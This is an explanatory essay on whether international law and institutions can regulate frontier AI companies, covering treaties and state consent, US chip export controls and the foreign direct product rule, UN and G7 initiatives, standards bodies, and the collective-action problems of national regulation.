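# Can existing international institutions regulate AI? State consent, export controls and private companies

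## How states make international rules and where AI companies fit in

International regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort by states to agree on common rules for AI systems and enforce them on the people who build and use those systems. Much of the debate concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A few private companies, mostly in the United States and China, build these models. International institutions, including the United Nations and its agencies, treaty secretariats and informal clubs such as the G7, have states as members and deal with governments. None of them can give orders to OpenAI or Alibaba. An international rule changes what such a company does only if a state turns the rule into national law and enforces it, or uses its control over something the company needs, such as chips.

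### State consent

International law has no legislature. A rule binds a state only if that state has accepted it, a principle known as state consent. States usually accept a rule by joining a treaty, which companies cannot do. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets out how treaties work, defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, whatever the document is called.

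A government normally consents to a large treaty in two steps. It signs the text and later ratifies it, which means that it formally declares itself bound, often after a vote in its parliament. Between signing and ratifying, its only duty is not to defeat the treaty's purpose, and that duty ends if it makes clear that it will not join. Once the treaty is in force, each party must carry it out in good faith and cannot use its own domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty can place an obligation on a state that has not joined only if that state accepts the obligation expressly and in writing.

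Changing a treaty also requires consent. Unless the treaty provides otherwise, an amendment binds only the parties that accept it, so some members can be bound by the old version and others by the new one. Drafters can avoid this by writing an easier amendment procedure into the original text, but then every state has to accept that procedure at the start. Because AI changes so fast, the amendment procedure may matter more than the treaty's substantive rules.

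A state can be bound by a rule it never specifically agreed to. A treaty rule can come to bind states outside the treaty as customary international law, which develops from what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it. The United States never ratified the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, for example, but treats many of its provisions as custom. States can also consent in advance, as they did when they joined the UN and agreed to carry out the Security Council's binding decisions. Neither route offers much for frontier AI at present. The technology is too new for settled state practice, and the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, can each veto any Council decision that would bind them.

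### Soft law and the first AI treaty

Most of what states have agreed about AI is soft law, meaning declarations, principles and codes that states or companies endorse without a legal duty to follow them. *Architecture Without an Architect* (Chesterman 2026), a review essay by a law professor in Singapore, describes the international response as "overwhelmingly non-binding". One of its examples is the Global Digital Compact, which UN member states adopted in 2024. In it, states commit to bring their digital legislation into line with international law by 2030, but they only "call on" technology companies to respect human rights. Participation in such initiatives is also uneven. Chesterman, who was principal researcher for the UN advisory body that made the count, reports that in 2024 seven states belonged to all seven of the most important initiatives and a hundred belonged to none.

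Soft law can influence behaviour without being legally binding. *International Law and Agreements*, a guide to how international commitments work in US law, states that political commitments do not change legal obligations but may carry significant moral and political weight. Chesterman notes that human rights law began with commitments that many states joined and that required little of them. According to *International AI Institutions*, a literature review of proposals for governing AI, informal standards can guide behaviour while negotiations over a binding instrument stall. But soft law provides no remedy when a state or company endorses a principle and then ignores it, because doing so breaks no law.

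The first binding treaty on AI came from the Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union. Its Framework Convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law places duties on governments. Each government must apply the treaty to its own public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, it must "address risks and impacts", and may choose to do so by applying the treaty's principles to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". The treaty does not cover national defence, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. Research and development on systems not yet available for use, which includes much of the work of training a new frontier model, is also exempt unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

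The treaty's progress shows how slowly states agree to be bound. In October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan but not China. Only the European Union had ratified, on 15 May 2026, and it declared that it would cover private companies through its own AI Act. Norway has declared that it will apply the treaty's principles to companies, while Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures". The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three from Council of Europe members, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. The EU is not a member, so all three of those were still missing two years after the treaty opened for signature.

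### From a treaty to a company

A treaty binds the states that ratify it, but it usually doesn't affect companies until national law changes. According to *International Agreements and U.S. Law*, a guide from the American Society of International Law, US courts give effect to a treaty provision only if it is "self-executing", meaning that judges can apply it as it stands, or if an act such as a statute has implemented it. Some other countries, including the Netherlands, let sufficiently precise treaties work directly as domestic law. Rules for an industry can seldom be applied directly in any country, because someone has to decide which firms must report, on what forms, to whom and under what penalty.

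The Chemical Weapons Convention went through every step from treaty to rules for companies. It bans chemical weapons, but many of their ingredients are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses, so the treaty also imposes declarations and inspections on ordinary industry. *About the CWC*, published by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), sets out the American steps. BIS is the Commerce Department agency that also runs US export controls on dual-use goods. The Senate agreed to ratification on 24 April 1997, with conditions. One required the president to certify that the treaty's limits on the most tightly controlled chemicals were not significantly harming the legitimate business of American chemical, biotechnology and pharmaceutical firms. In October 1998 Congress passed an implementing act that let the government demand declarations and access for inspectors. An executive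 order of June 1999 authorized the Commerce Department to write the detailed rules, which appeared in the Federal Register (1999) on 30 December. American companies that handle certain chemicals now file declarations with BIS, and international inspectors may visit their plants.

A rule made by states can therefore apply inside private factories. It took 32 months to get from the Senate's vote to the regulations, and an AI company now releases several generations of models in that time. Each step also gave a domestic body the chance to delay or weaken the rule. If Congress had refused to pass the act, the other treaty parties would have had a complaint against the United States, but not against any chemical company. Congress can also override a treaty later in domestic law, as ASIL points out, though the United States would then be in breach of its obligations to the other parties.

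### Export controls and the foreign direct product rule

An export control is a national law that requires a government licence before listed goods, software or technology go to certain places or users. The exporter checks the item, destination and buyer against the rules, and applies to the licensing agency if a licence is required. The agency then refuses the licence or grants it, often with conditions. The law binds companies as soon as it takes effect, and states do not need a new treaty to adopt it.

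States coordinate their export control lists through four informal groups of supplier states: the Nuclear Suppliers Group (1975), the Australia Group for chemical and biological items (1985), the Missile Technology Control Regime (1987) and the Wassenaar Arrangement for conventional arms and related dual-use goods (1996). All four decide by consensus, and each member applies the decisions through its own law.

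Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, argued in June 2026 that export controls traditionally apply to all recipients and serve shared security aims, whereas trade sanctions single out a state or buyer in order to change its behaviour. They also warned that this distinction is fading. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China specifically, and has lately used such controls as leverage in trade talks. China has responded with controls on critical minerals. The distinction matters because a supplier state can join a control on a dangerous item without taking sides, but it can't do so when the control is meant to hold back one rival.

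Ordinary export controls apply to goods that leave the country. The foreign direct product rule extends American law to goods made abroad with American technology. The rule dates from May 1959, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *US Government Clarifies, Reorganizes and Renames Descriptions of How Foreign-Produced Items*, which described four versions shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. By October 2026 there were eleven, according to *Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR) Explained* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide for Japanese exporters.

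The foreign-direct product rule for advanced computing, in the November 2024 text of BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, sets one condition on the item and another on its destination. The item must be a listed advanced chip, or contain one. It must also be the direct product of specified American technology or software, or come from a plant where an essential piece of equipment, which can be testing equipment, is itself a direct product of such technology or software. For the destination condition, the seller must know, in the broad sense the regulations give that word, that the item is going to a listed country, or to a company anywhere in the world with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

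Suppose a factory in Taiwan makes a listed AI chip to a European design, and the buyer is a Chinese company with a data centre in Malaysia. No American firm takes part in the sale, and the chip never enters the United States. The seller will still normally need a licence from the US government if the factory relies on American machines of the specified kind.

Taiwan and Malaysia do not have to consent to any of this. The rule works because foreign manufacturers depend on American inputs and fear losing them. It also gives Washington a way to pressure its allies. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, urged the government to use the rule to extend a China-wide ban to chipmaking tools from allied countries if those countries would not align their controls with American ones.

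### The supply chain of frontier AI

Frontier AI depends on a long chain of specialised industries, and a few firms dominate most of its links.

| Stage | What happens there | Leading firms and their home countries |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Engineers lay out processors that perform the arithmetic of AI models in parallel | Nvidia, with AMD, Google and Broadcom behind it (United States); Huawei (China) |
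| Fabrication | Factories etch the designs onto silicon wafers | TSMC (Taiwan), far ahead of Samsung (South Korea) and Intel (United States); SMIC (China) |
| Lithography | Machines project the circuit patterns onto the wafer with light | ASML (Netherlands), the only seller of the extreme-ultraviolet machines used for the most advanced chips |
| Memory | Stacks of fast memory sit beside the processor and feed it data | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) |
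| Data centres | Tens of thousands of chips or more run together as one system | Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle (United States); Alibaba and Tencent (China) |
| Developers | Companies train the models and sell access to them | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (United States); DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI (China) |

American firms also supply much of the software that chip designers use and, together with Tokyo Electron of Japan, many of the other machines in a chip factory. The foreign direct product rule applies to plants in Taiwan and South Korea because they use this American technology. China has a firm at nearly every stage, but its chipmakers trail the leaders and cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines.

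The chokepoints of frontier AI are concentrated in a few firms and jurisdictions. Chesterman calls this concentration the greatest barrier to coordinated action, since those firms decide what to build, with what safeguards and when to release it. But it also means that hardware controls need the cooperation of perhaps half a dozen governments, while a global treaty would need nearly two hundred. Governments have less control over trained models than over hardware. A model's weights are numbers stored in a file, and anyone who has the file can run the model on suitable hardware. Once a company publishes the weights, customs checks can't keep users from getting the model.

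### What it takes to regulate

To regulate an industry, an institution has to set rules, check whether companies follow them, enforce them against those that do not, and revise them as the technology changes. *International AI Institutions* treats norm-setting and enforcement as separate institutional models, and in practice different bodies often divide these tasks. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, states wrote the rules together, international inspectors help check compliance, and national authorities punish violations. The Global Digital Compact includes requests to AI companies but gives nobody the power to enforce them. BIS can act quickly because it writes, enforces and revises American export rules without waiting for other states, but it answers to one government and its rules can change with an election.

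There are five competing views on who should regulate AI. Some people would extend existing institutions, while others argue that institutions built on state consent cannot regulate AI at all. A third group favors the more coercive approach of making access to chips and markets conditional on meeting agreed standards. A fourth wants a new treaty body with powers to inspect, and a fifth would rely on national law and private oversight instead. These groups disagree about whether supplier states can agree on what to control, whether chip controls limit who can build advanced AI, whether rules made by states reach companies, and whether the United States and China will accept binding limits.

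## The case for working through the institutions that exist

Governments have already set up several international bodies and agreements on AI. The United Nations has a scientific panel and a global forum, the G7 has a code of conduct for developers, the Council of Europe has its treaty, and standards bodies have published dozens of technical standards. Political scientists call this arrangement a regime complex, meaning a set of overlapping international bodies and agreements on one subject with no single body in charge. People who want to regulate AI through existing institutions think this arrangement is the right one. They want governments to fund its parts properly and connect them before trying to build a world AI agency.

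Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) argue for working through existing institutions in *Global AI governance*, published in the journal International Affairs. They begin by admitting that these institutions are weak. The institutions mostly work separately, and much of what states have agreed is so vague that rivals can endorse it without changing what they do. For instance, every G20 member supports fairness in AI, but according to the paper, the EU takes this to require bans on facial recognition, while China permits systems that recognise a person's ethnicity.

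The case for building on existing institutions, despite their weaknesses, rests on what states can achieve now. States see AI as a source of military and economic advantage, and no higher authority can assure them that rivals will keep their promises. International institutions are supposed to ease that mistrust, but many are gridlocked, with overlapping mandates and far more members than their founders planned for. A new agency would have to overcome both the mistrust and the gridlock before it could start work. Existing bodies can make progress wherever some group of states is willing, even when talks elsewhere have stalled.

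### Why not one agency?

The best-known alternative is an "IAEA for AI", modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. OpenAI's founders proposed one for superintelligence in spring 2023, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres soon backed the idea. Roberts and colleagues think it would fail. Drawing on a 2020 article by Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp, they argue that governments would have to fix the agency's mandate in advance, and that AI changes too fast for a fixed mandate to stay suitable. They also argue that the agency would need unprecedented powers, including access to what private companies are developing, and that those companies would have strong commercial reasons to capture it.

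They also argue that AI lacks the physical bottlenecks that make nuclear material controllable. This is doubtful, given how few firms can make the chips that frontier models need. The claim is much stronger for models whose weights are already public, and for everyday harms, such as bias in hiring software, that require no special hardware.

The IAEA opened in 1957 but gained substantial powers only after states concluded the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, helped by wide agreement that nuclear weapons threatened everyone's survival. Roberts and colleagues saw no comparable agreement about AI in 2024. Scientists, at least, have since moved closer to one. In July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a UN body whose 40 members include Americans, Chinese and a Russian, warned that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead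 to catastrophic outcomes". The members serve in a personal capacity, so the warning does not commit their governments.

The panel's existence also supports Roberts and colleagues' main argument by showing that they were too pessimistic on one point. They wanted an expert body to give the scattered institutions common goals and thought the UN was the best home for it, but they doubted that states could agree to create one. They suggested the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that does economic research and sets policy standards, as a stopgap. The General Assembly set up the UN panel a year later.

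The main precedent Roberts and colleagues cite is climate policy. After the Copenhagen conference of 2009 failed to produce a meaningful global deal, governments put less weight on central bargaining and encouraged cities, regions and companies to act on their own, with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change supplying the science. Roberts and colleagues concede that states compete harder over AI than over climate, and that some climate pledges came to nothing, though they cite research that found the boldest pledges were the most credible. The comparison is also weaker because decentralised climate action developed around treaties already in force, including the UN's framework treaty on climate and the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, whereas the only general treaty on AI has not entered into force.

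### Dividing up the work

In the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick identify four tasks: building a shared scientific understanding of AI, setting norms and standards for its use, spreading its benefits to poorer countries, and protecting collective security against destabilising uses. These tasks need different participants, so a single body with one membership would suit some and obstruct the rest. Spreading the benefits requires almost every state to take part, technical standards require the involvement of companies, and work on military risks may be possible only among a few states.

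A regime complex can also start work without a treaty. Klein and Patrick expect that negotiating conventions will be impossible for many AI issues in the short and medium term. States can meanwhile agree on principles, try them out, and write the successful ones into law later.

None of the four functions involves enforcing rules against companies. Klein and Patrick expect much AI regulation to happen in domestic law. International rules would hold governments and companies accountable, and "backstops" would cover cases where a government can't or won't act. This makes their position more modest and more plausible than it first sounds. Existing institutions would provide evidence and common rules to the states that regulate AI and put pressure on them, but whether that is enough depends on whether those states act.

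### How a code of conduct spread

Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, go further and treat overlap between institutions as an advantage. They write for Brookings and the Centre for European Policy Studies, two think tanks whose donors include Microsoft and Meta. They compare AI governance with the internet, where traffic takes another path if one link fails. They also see several bodies working on the same problem as natural experiments, some of which will fail while others do better than expected.

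The best example for supporters of existing institutions begins with the G7. In 2016 Japan proposed that the group's digital ministers study AI. The ministers passed the project to the OECD, which adopted AI principles in 2019. Forty-four countries took them up, and the G20 based a declaration on them. When ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, Japan was about to chair the G7 again, and it launched the Hiroshima AI Process on generative AI. The White House meanwhile obtained voluntary commitments from the main American developers, and these became the basis of the G7's principles and code of conduct for companies building advanced AI. Another 49 governments joined a group that supports the code. The OECD then designed a scheme in which companies report on how they apply it.

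The defenders of existing institutions have a point about speed. The G7 adopted the code eleven months after ChatGPT's release. After years of negotiation over the Chemical Weapons Convention, the United States took another 32 months to get from the Senate's approval to rules for chemical companies. The G7 was quick partly because its members did not have to pass any laws, which is also why a company can ignore the code without penalty.

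The scheme's later history shows another weakness of networks. Officials updated the reporting framework at a meeting of G7 digital ministers in May 2026. The leaders' texts from the G7 summit in Évian, France, the following month did not mention it, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The leaders focused more on children's online safety, supply chains and infrastructure. The OECD can keep the scheme running, but the G7's chair changes every year, and political interest tends to change with it.

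### The United Nations panel and dialogue

General Assembly resolution 79/325, adopted in August 2025, created a scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel gathers evidence, and its co-chairs are the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. At the Dialogue, governments discuss policy, and companies, researchers and civil society groups take part.

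The panel published its first report on 1 July 2026. The panel's mandate is to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", and the co-chairs made no recommendations because they thought that would politicise the evidence. The report still makes clear how little governance there is. Dozens of instruments for building ethics and human rights into AI are in use, but they are fragmented and their effects in practice are rarely measured. Most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess a frontier model. The panel plans a brief on how effective the existing instruments are, which would help both sides of this debate because defenders of the regime complex have so far had to argue mostly from analogy.

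The dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations came from 163 countries, with more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. In 2024, the UN's advisory body had found that about a hundred states belonged to none of the main AI initiatives. The dialogue partly fixes this by giving every UN member a seat in at least one global forum on AI. But its purpose, as quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, is to "discuss international cooperation" and "share best practices and lessons learned", not to make rules.

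Governments also want different things from the forum than other participants do. In the more than 1,500 written submissions that organisers received before the meeting, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first. This means help with the infrastructure, skills and institutions that poorer countries need to use and govern AI. Most other groups put safety first. The US sent a working-level delegation, and its speaker stressed adoption and economic growth. A forum that governments steer will probably spend more time on access to AI than on restraining the companies that build it.

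The dialogue's second session will take place in New York in May 2027, and the panel's next annual report will inform it. The General Assembly has not authorised any later sessions. It gave the panel a three-year term, so unless states extend the dialogue, the panel will continue after the meetings it was set up to inform have ended.

This position also depends on better-funded institutions, but governments have been much less willing to pay for common institutions than for AI projects they control. Kerry and colleagues describe how the UN advisory body proposed a fund for AI capacity-building, managed by the UN Secretariat, and how the General Assembly chose to rely on partnerships and existing mechanisms instead. States also passed over the advisory body's proposal for a UN office to coordinate technical standards. At about the same time, the United States announced its own $100 million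 programme, with $30 million from its aid budget and the rest from AI companies in money or credits.

### What the Council of Europe convention adds

The Council of Europe's convention is the one part of the complex with binding general rules on AI. In October 2026 it was four ratifications short of entering into force. The Dutch Treaty Database lists 15 Council members that have signed in their own names. If three of them and one more signatory ratified the treaty, it would take effect after a waiting period of about three months.

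The treaty's requirements are stronger than its slow start suggests. Each party must adopt measures to identify, assess and reduce the risks of AI systems. Where appropriate, these must include testing before a system's first use and again after significant changes. Each party must also consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. Within two years of joining, and regularly after that, it must report on what it has done about public authorities and private companies. The reports go to a Conference of the Parties, where member governments can make recommendations, help settle disputes and discuss amendments.

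The conference cannot impose a penalty, and it will never deal with a company directly. A state can also change how it covers private companies at any time. Defenders of gradual change can point out that a cautious government may start with the looser option, "other appropriate measures", and tighten its approach later, though a government can also loosen its approach. The Council of Europe designed the convention as a framework to which states can add more specific agreements, one of which could in principle cover frontier models.

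Roberts and colleagues saw promise in the draft because parties would have to turn it into domestic law. They also warned that states have been slow to ratify the organisation's treaties, and that countries that had not helped draft earlier ones refused to join and pressed for a UN process instead. Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay have signed this treaty, so its appeal reaches well beyond Europe, but China's absence matters more for frontier AI.

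### Declarations, safety institutes and standards

UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI is the most widely adopted agreement on AI ethics and one of the least demanding. All 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, adopted it in November 2021. The United States was not a member then, and although it later rejoined, it had not adopted the text as of March 2024. By 2023, fewer than a quarter of the adopting states were working with UNESCO on the tools meant to put it into practice, and the rest faced no consequences.

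The AI summits have produced more than declarations. At the first, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, 28 countries including China signed a declaration and agreed to commission an expert report on the state of the science. China did not sign the declaration from the next summit, in Seoul. The third, in Paris in February 2025, covered much more than safety. Each host can reshape the series, so the summits are flexible, but a commitment made at one may get little attention at the next.

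The most useful product of the summits is a network of AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that study and test advanced models. By early 2025 Britain, the United States, South Korea, Canada and France had each set up or announced an institute. The EU's AI Office and a Singaporean body do similar work and belong to the network. China has a separate association of universities and research institutes.

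These institutes are the closest thing the regime complex has to inspectors. The American one, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, made agreements to test models before release with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Its access depends on those agreements. The institutes also depend on their own governments. A US executive order of June 2026 set up a separate voluntary scheme for early access to frontier models, led by the Treasury and two security agencies, and gave only a consultative role to the standards institute that houses the testing centre. Tanner and colleagues found it unclear whether the new scheme would connect to the centre's evaluations. An international network of testers is of limited use if its best-informed member can't share what it learns.

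Technical standards can influence companies more directly. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are non-governmental bodies that publish specifications for industry. In early 2025, their joint committee on AI had members from 59 countries and had published 21 standards, with eight more in preparation. The standards describe how a company can manage risk, for example, in far more detail than a declaration could. They are voluntary, but a law can rely on them. The EU AI Act uses technical standards to judge whether systems meet its requirements, with a strong preference for international ones. The European committee that prepares standards for the Act approved its first in 2026.

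Companies have the expertise to help write these standards and can afford to send people to the meetings, but Roberts and colleagues observe that they have the least to gain from strict protections. Civil society groups have more to gain but little money or technical staff, and Roberts and colleagues doubt that they could influence the result even if the committees admitted more of them.

The table below applies the four tasks of a regulator to each body.

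| Body | Sets rules | Checks companies | Enforces | Revises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel and dialogue | No; they provide evidence and a place to talk | No | No | New panel report each year |
| OECD and G7 | Voluntary principles and a code for developers | Companies report on themselves | No | Quickly, when the G7 is interested |
| Council of Europe convention | Binding on parties, once in force | Left to each state, which reports on its measures | Only through national law | By agreement among the parties |
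| UNESCO | Voluntary recommendation to states | No | No | Needs a new decision by its members |
| AI summits | Voluntary declarations | No | No | Each host sets a new agenda |
| Safety institutes | No; they develop tests and guidance | Some test models, with the developer's consent | No | Can update tests as models change |
| ISO and IEC | Detailed voluntary standards | No | Only where a law or contract requires compliance | By agreement in committee |

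### Forum shopping

When several bodies have overlapping responsibilities, a state or company can choose whichever suits it best. This is called forum shopping, and even defenders of a regime complex consider it a serious drawback. ISO, the IEC, the International Telecommunication Union and a professional engineers' association all write AI standards, so a company can choose among them. States can go further and found a rival body. The Carnegie Endowment paper warned in 2024 that competition between the United States and China made this especially likely.

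Separate groups have since formed around China and the United States. China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and 29 countries, none of them Western, had signed its founding agreement by the summer of 2026. The United States leads Pax Silica, a group on AI and chip supply chains that had 24 signatories by then. Brookings reported that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called at the Évian summit for another body, "a U.S.-led standards body" that would cooperate with democracies.

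Klein and Patrick reply that governments can limit the damage by agreeing on shared principles early and by keeping rivals talking on at least some subjects. They praised Britain for inviting China to Bletchley. Roberts and colleagues propose that the various bodies agree on who does what, share information and set up ways to resolve conflicts between their rules. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) lays some of the groundwork by describing a framework for mapping how the overlapping bodies relate to one another.

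For now, forum shopping probably does less harm than the number of forums suggests, because almost all of them produce voluntary rules. A company gains little by escaping a code it could ignore. The danger grows as the rules gain legal effect. Once regulators accept compliance with a standard as evidence of compliance with the law, companies have good reason to steer the work towards the most lenient committee. The remedies that Roberts and colleagues propose would therefore have to be in place before the complex becomes strong, and at present no one has the authority to impose them. Participants in a July 2026 discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised were sceptical about what the General Assembly could achieve without cooperation between the United States and China on specific issues. One suggested that the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate the work of others. That could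 at least reduce duplication, but the UN would have no say over who takes part.

### The lack of enforcement

None of these bodies can fine a frontier developer or stop it from releasing a model. Defenders of the regime complex have several answers to this objection, some better than others.

Existing institutions can use peer pressure to influence governments. Roberts and colleagues suggest that the OECD could rank countries, publish indicators of good governance and recommend ways to reduce specific harms, so that governments that fall behind have to explain themselves. They point to tax, where the G20 gave the OECD part of the work on international rules and, with it, a broader mandate. They doubt that the G20 would do the same for AI. Rankings also put the pressure on governments, and a government that wants its companies to win a technological race may not mind a poor score for caution.

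Kerry and colleagues rely more on the example of the internet, which runs on standards that a loose collection of organisations maintains with little government involvement. They admit that this system let harmful content spread and that engineers had to add security and privacy later. A deeper problem with the comparison is that safety standards don't enforce themselves as internet protocols do. Companies follow the protocols because a device that ignores them can't communicate with the rest of the network, but a developer that skips an expensive safety test can still sell its model, and may get it to market sooner than a competitor that ran the test.

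National governments can enforce international rules. Their courts and regulators already have the power to punish companies, and an international body can give them good standards and evidence so that each country doesn't have to develop these alone. Rules in one large market can change a product everywhere if the company finds it cheaper to build to the strictest rules than to make several versions. European privacy law spread partly in this way, and the EU hopes its AI Act will do the same.

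This answer works only as well as the national laws behind it. In 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months, though the Act's transparency rules took effect on schedule in August. By contrast, in the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, an executive order of June 2026 lets developers voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access to a frontier model before release, and expressly rules out any mandatory licence or approval.

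## The case that institutions built on state consent cannot regulate AI

Sceptics doubt that more money or better coordination would make these panels, codes and summits much more effective. They think the design is the problem, because these institutions deal with states while private companies control frontier AI. Simon Chesterman, the law professor who worked on the UN advisory body's report, has developed this argument in three essays. *The Tragedy of AI Governance* appeared on the website Just Security while the EU AI Act was still a draft. *Silicon Sovereigns* appeared in the American Journal of International Law in 2026, and *Architecture Without an Architect*, a review of a book on AI governance by Matthijs Maas, followed in October 2026.

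Together the essays support an argument with four premises:

1. An international institution can bind only states that have agreed to be bound, and it reaches companies only through those states.
2. Private companies make the most important decisions about frontier AI.
3. The states that could control those companies hold back, because each fears driving innovation abroad.
4. The processes through which states could act together work badly, and they seldom produce major new institutions without a crisis.

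If all four are true, institutions built on state consent will not regulate frontier AI, or at least not before it has done serious harm.

Some lawyers would dispute even the first premise. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that states already have a legal duty to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI, even without a new treaty. They base this duty on the right to life and on the precautionary principle, which calls for preventive action against grave harm before the science is certain. Their reading would have no effect until governments accepted it, and the duty would still fall on states rather than on companies such as OpenAI.

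### Power in private hands

In 2014 universities released most machine-learning models. In 2022 industry released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI Index tracked. Chesterman also reports that in 2021 the US government spent $1.5 billion on academic AI research outside defence, and Google spent as much on its DeepMind laboratory alone.

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), published by the London think tank Chatham House, makes a similar sceptical case. It cites industry estimates that the largest cloud companies would invest $527 billion in 2026, while the EU set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the problem, since a regulator does not need to own data centres. But it does need staff who understand the models and a legal right to examine them, and most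 governments are short of both.

Chesterman adds that international organisations are badly suited to direct participation by companies, and often strongly opposed to it. This is less true than when he first wrote it, because companies took part in the UN's Global Dialogue in July 2026. But taking part in a discussion creates no obligations, and states still treat companies as outsiders in the texts they adopt.

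His main example is the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted on 22 September 2024 as an annex to a broader declaration, the Pact for the Future. States make a commitment about their own laws in paragraph 23 but only "call on" companies in paragraph 25. A General Assembly resolution on AI from March 2024 similarly "encourages the private sector" to follow applicable international and domestic law, even though companies are already required to obey domestic law.

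State consent explains only part of this asymmetry. States cannot sign a promise on a company's behalf, but in paragraph 25 they could have promised to pass laws requiring companies to respect human rights, much as the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention promised to regulate their chemical industries. The wording therefore reflects what governments wanted as much as what international law allows. Some governments resisted even this mild, non-binding text. According to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, more than ten states objected to drafts of the Compact, and Russia and five allies tried at the last minute to add a paragraph to the Pact barring UN intervention in domestic matters.

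### Why each state holds back

Governments can regulate companies in their own territory without other states' consent. Chesterman thinks most governments worry more about regulating too much than too little, because companies and researchers can move. The worry has some basis. He cites the United States, which fell behind in stem-cell research after restrictions in 2001. According to Chatham House, France and Germany cited competitiveness when they successfully lobbied to weaken the EU AI Act's requirements for the large models that other products run on.

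This is a collective action problem, in which each party's sensible choice leaves everyone worse off. Suppose, for example, that countries A and B each have an AI industry and choose between strict and light regulation. The numbers are invented. Higher is better, and A's result comes first.

| | B regulates strictly | B regulates lightly |
|---|---|---|
| **A regulates strictly** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A regulates lightly** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

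Suppose states A and B each choose between strict and light rules for AI. If B chooses strict rules, A gets 3 points from strict rules and 4 from light ones, because some of B's companies and investors then move to A. If B chooses light rules, A gets 1 point from strict rules and 2 from light ones. A does better with light rules whatever B does, and B faces the same choice. Both therefore choose light rules and get 2 points each, although each would get 3 if both chose strict rules. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

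A promise to be strict does not solve the problem, because each country gains by breaking it, but a penalty can. If an institution could impose a penalty of 2 on any country with light rules, the 4 in the table would fall to 2 and each 2 in the bottom-right cell would fall to 0. Strict regulation would then give each country a better result whatever the other did. Both countries have a reason to create such an institution, since it would raise their results from 2 to 3. The example therefore shows that states have to consent to enforcement as well as to the rule, not that institutions built on consent must fail. States have not given any of the existing AI bodies the power to enforce rules.

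All this assumes that governments rank the outcomes as the table does. A government that thinks strict rules do more harm than they prevent will prefer a world where everyone regulates lightly. This is called a deadlock, and it leaves a treaty with no shared goal to secure. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game that is a deadlock in any single round, because two players who cut corners do better than two who are careful. Over the whole race, mutual caution becomes the better result only when the maximum risk that builds up from cutting corners exceeds about 13 per cent. US Vice President JD Vance sounded closer to deadlock than to dilemma when he warned at the Paris summit in 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.

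The ranking can also change in the other direction. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would carry so much risk of war and loss of control that the United States and China would each rather hold back, provided the other did too. Neither would then gain by cheating, and even imperfect checks on compliance could give them enough confidence to cooperate. The argument covers races between states, not companies moving to laxer countries, and it works only if both governments see the danger in the same way.

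The fear of losing out may also be mistaken. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that leads in AI are too short-lived to justify giving up safety rules, noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. Abiri also argues that good regulation often helps innovation, but much of the research behind that claim concerns environmental rules, so it is weaker evidence for AI. Even if the fear is mistaken, it can still stop a government from regulating.

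Chesterman calls the result a tragedy because the companies with the most power to make AI safer have the least interest in limiting themselves, while users, who have an interest in safer AI, have almost no power.

### Do new institutions need a catastrophe?

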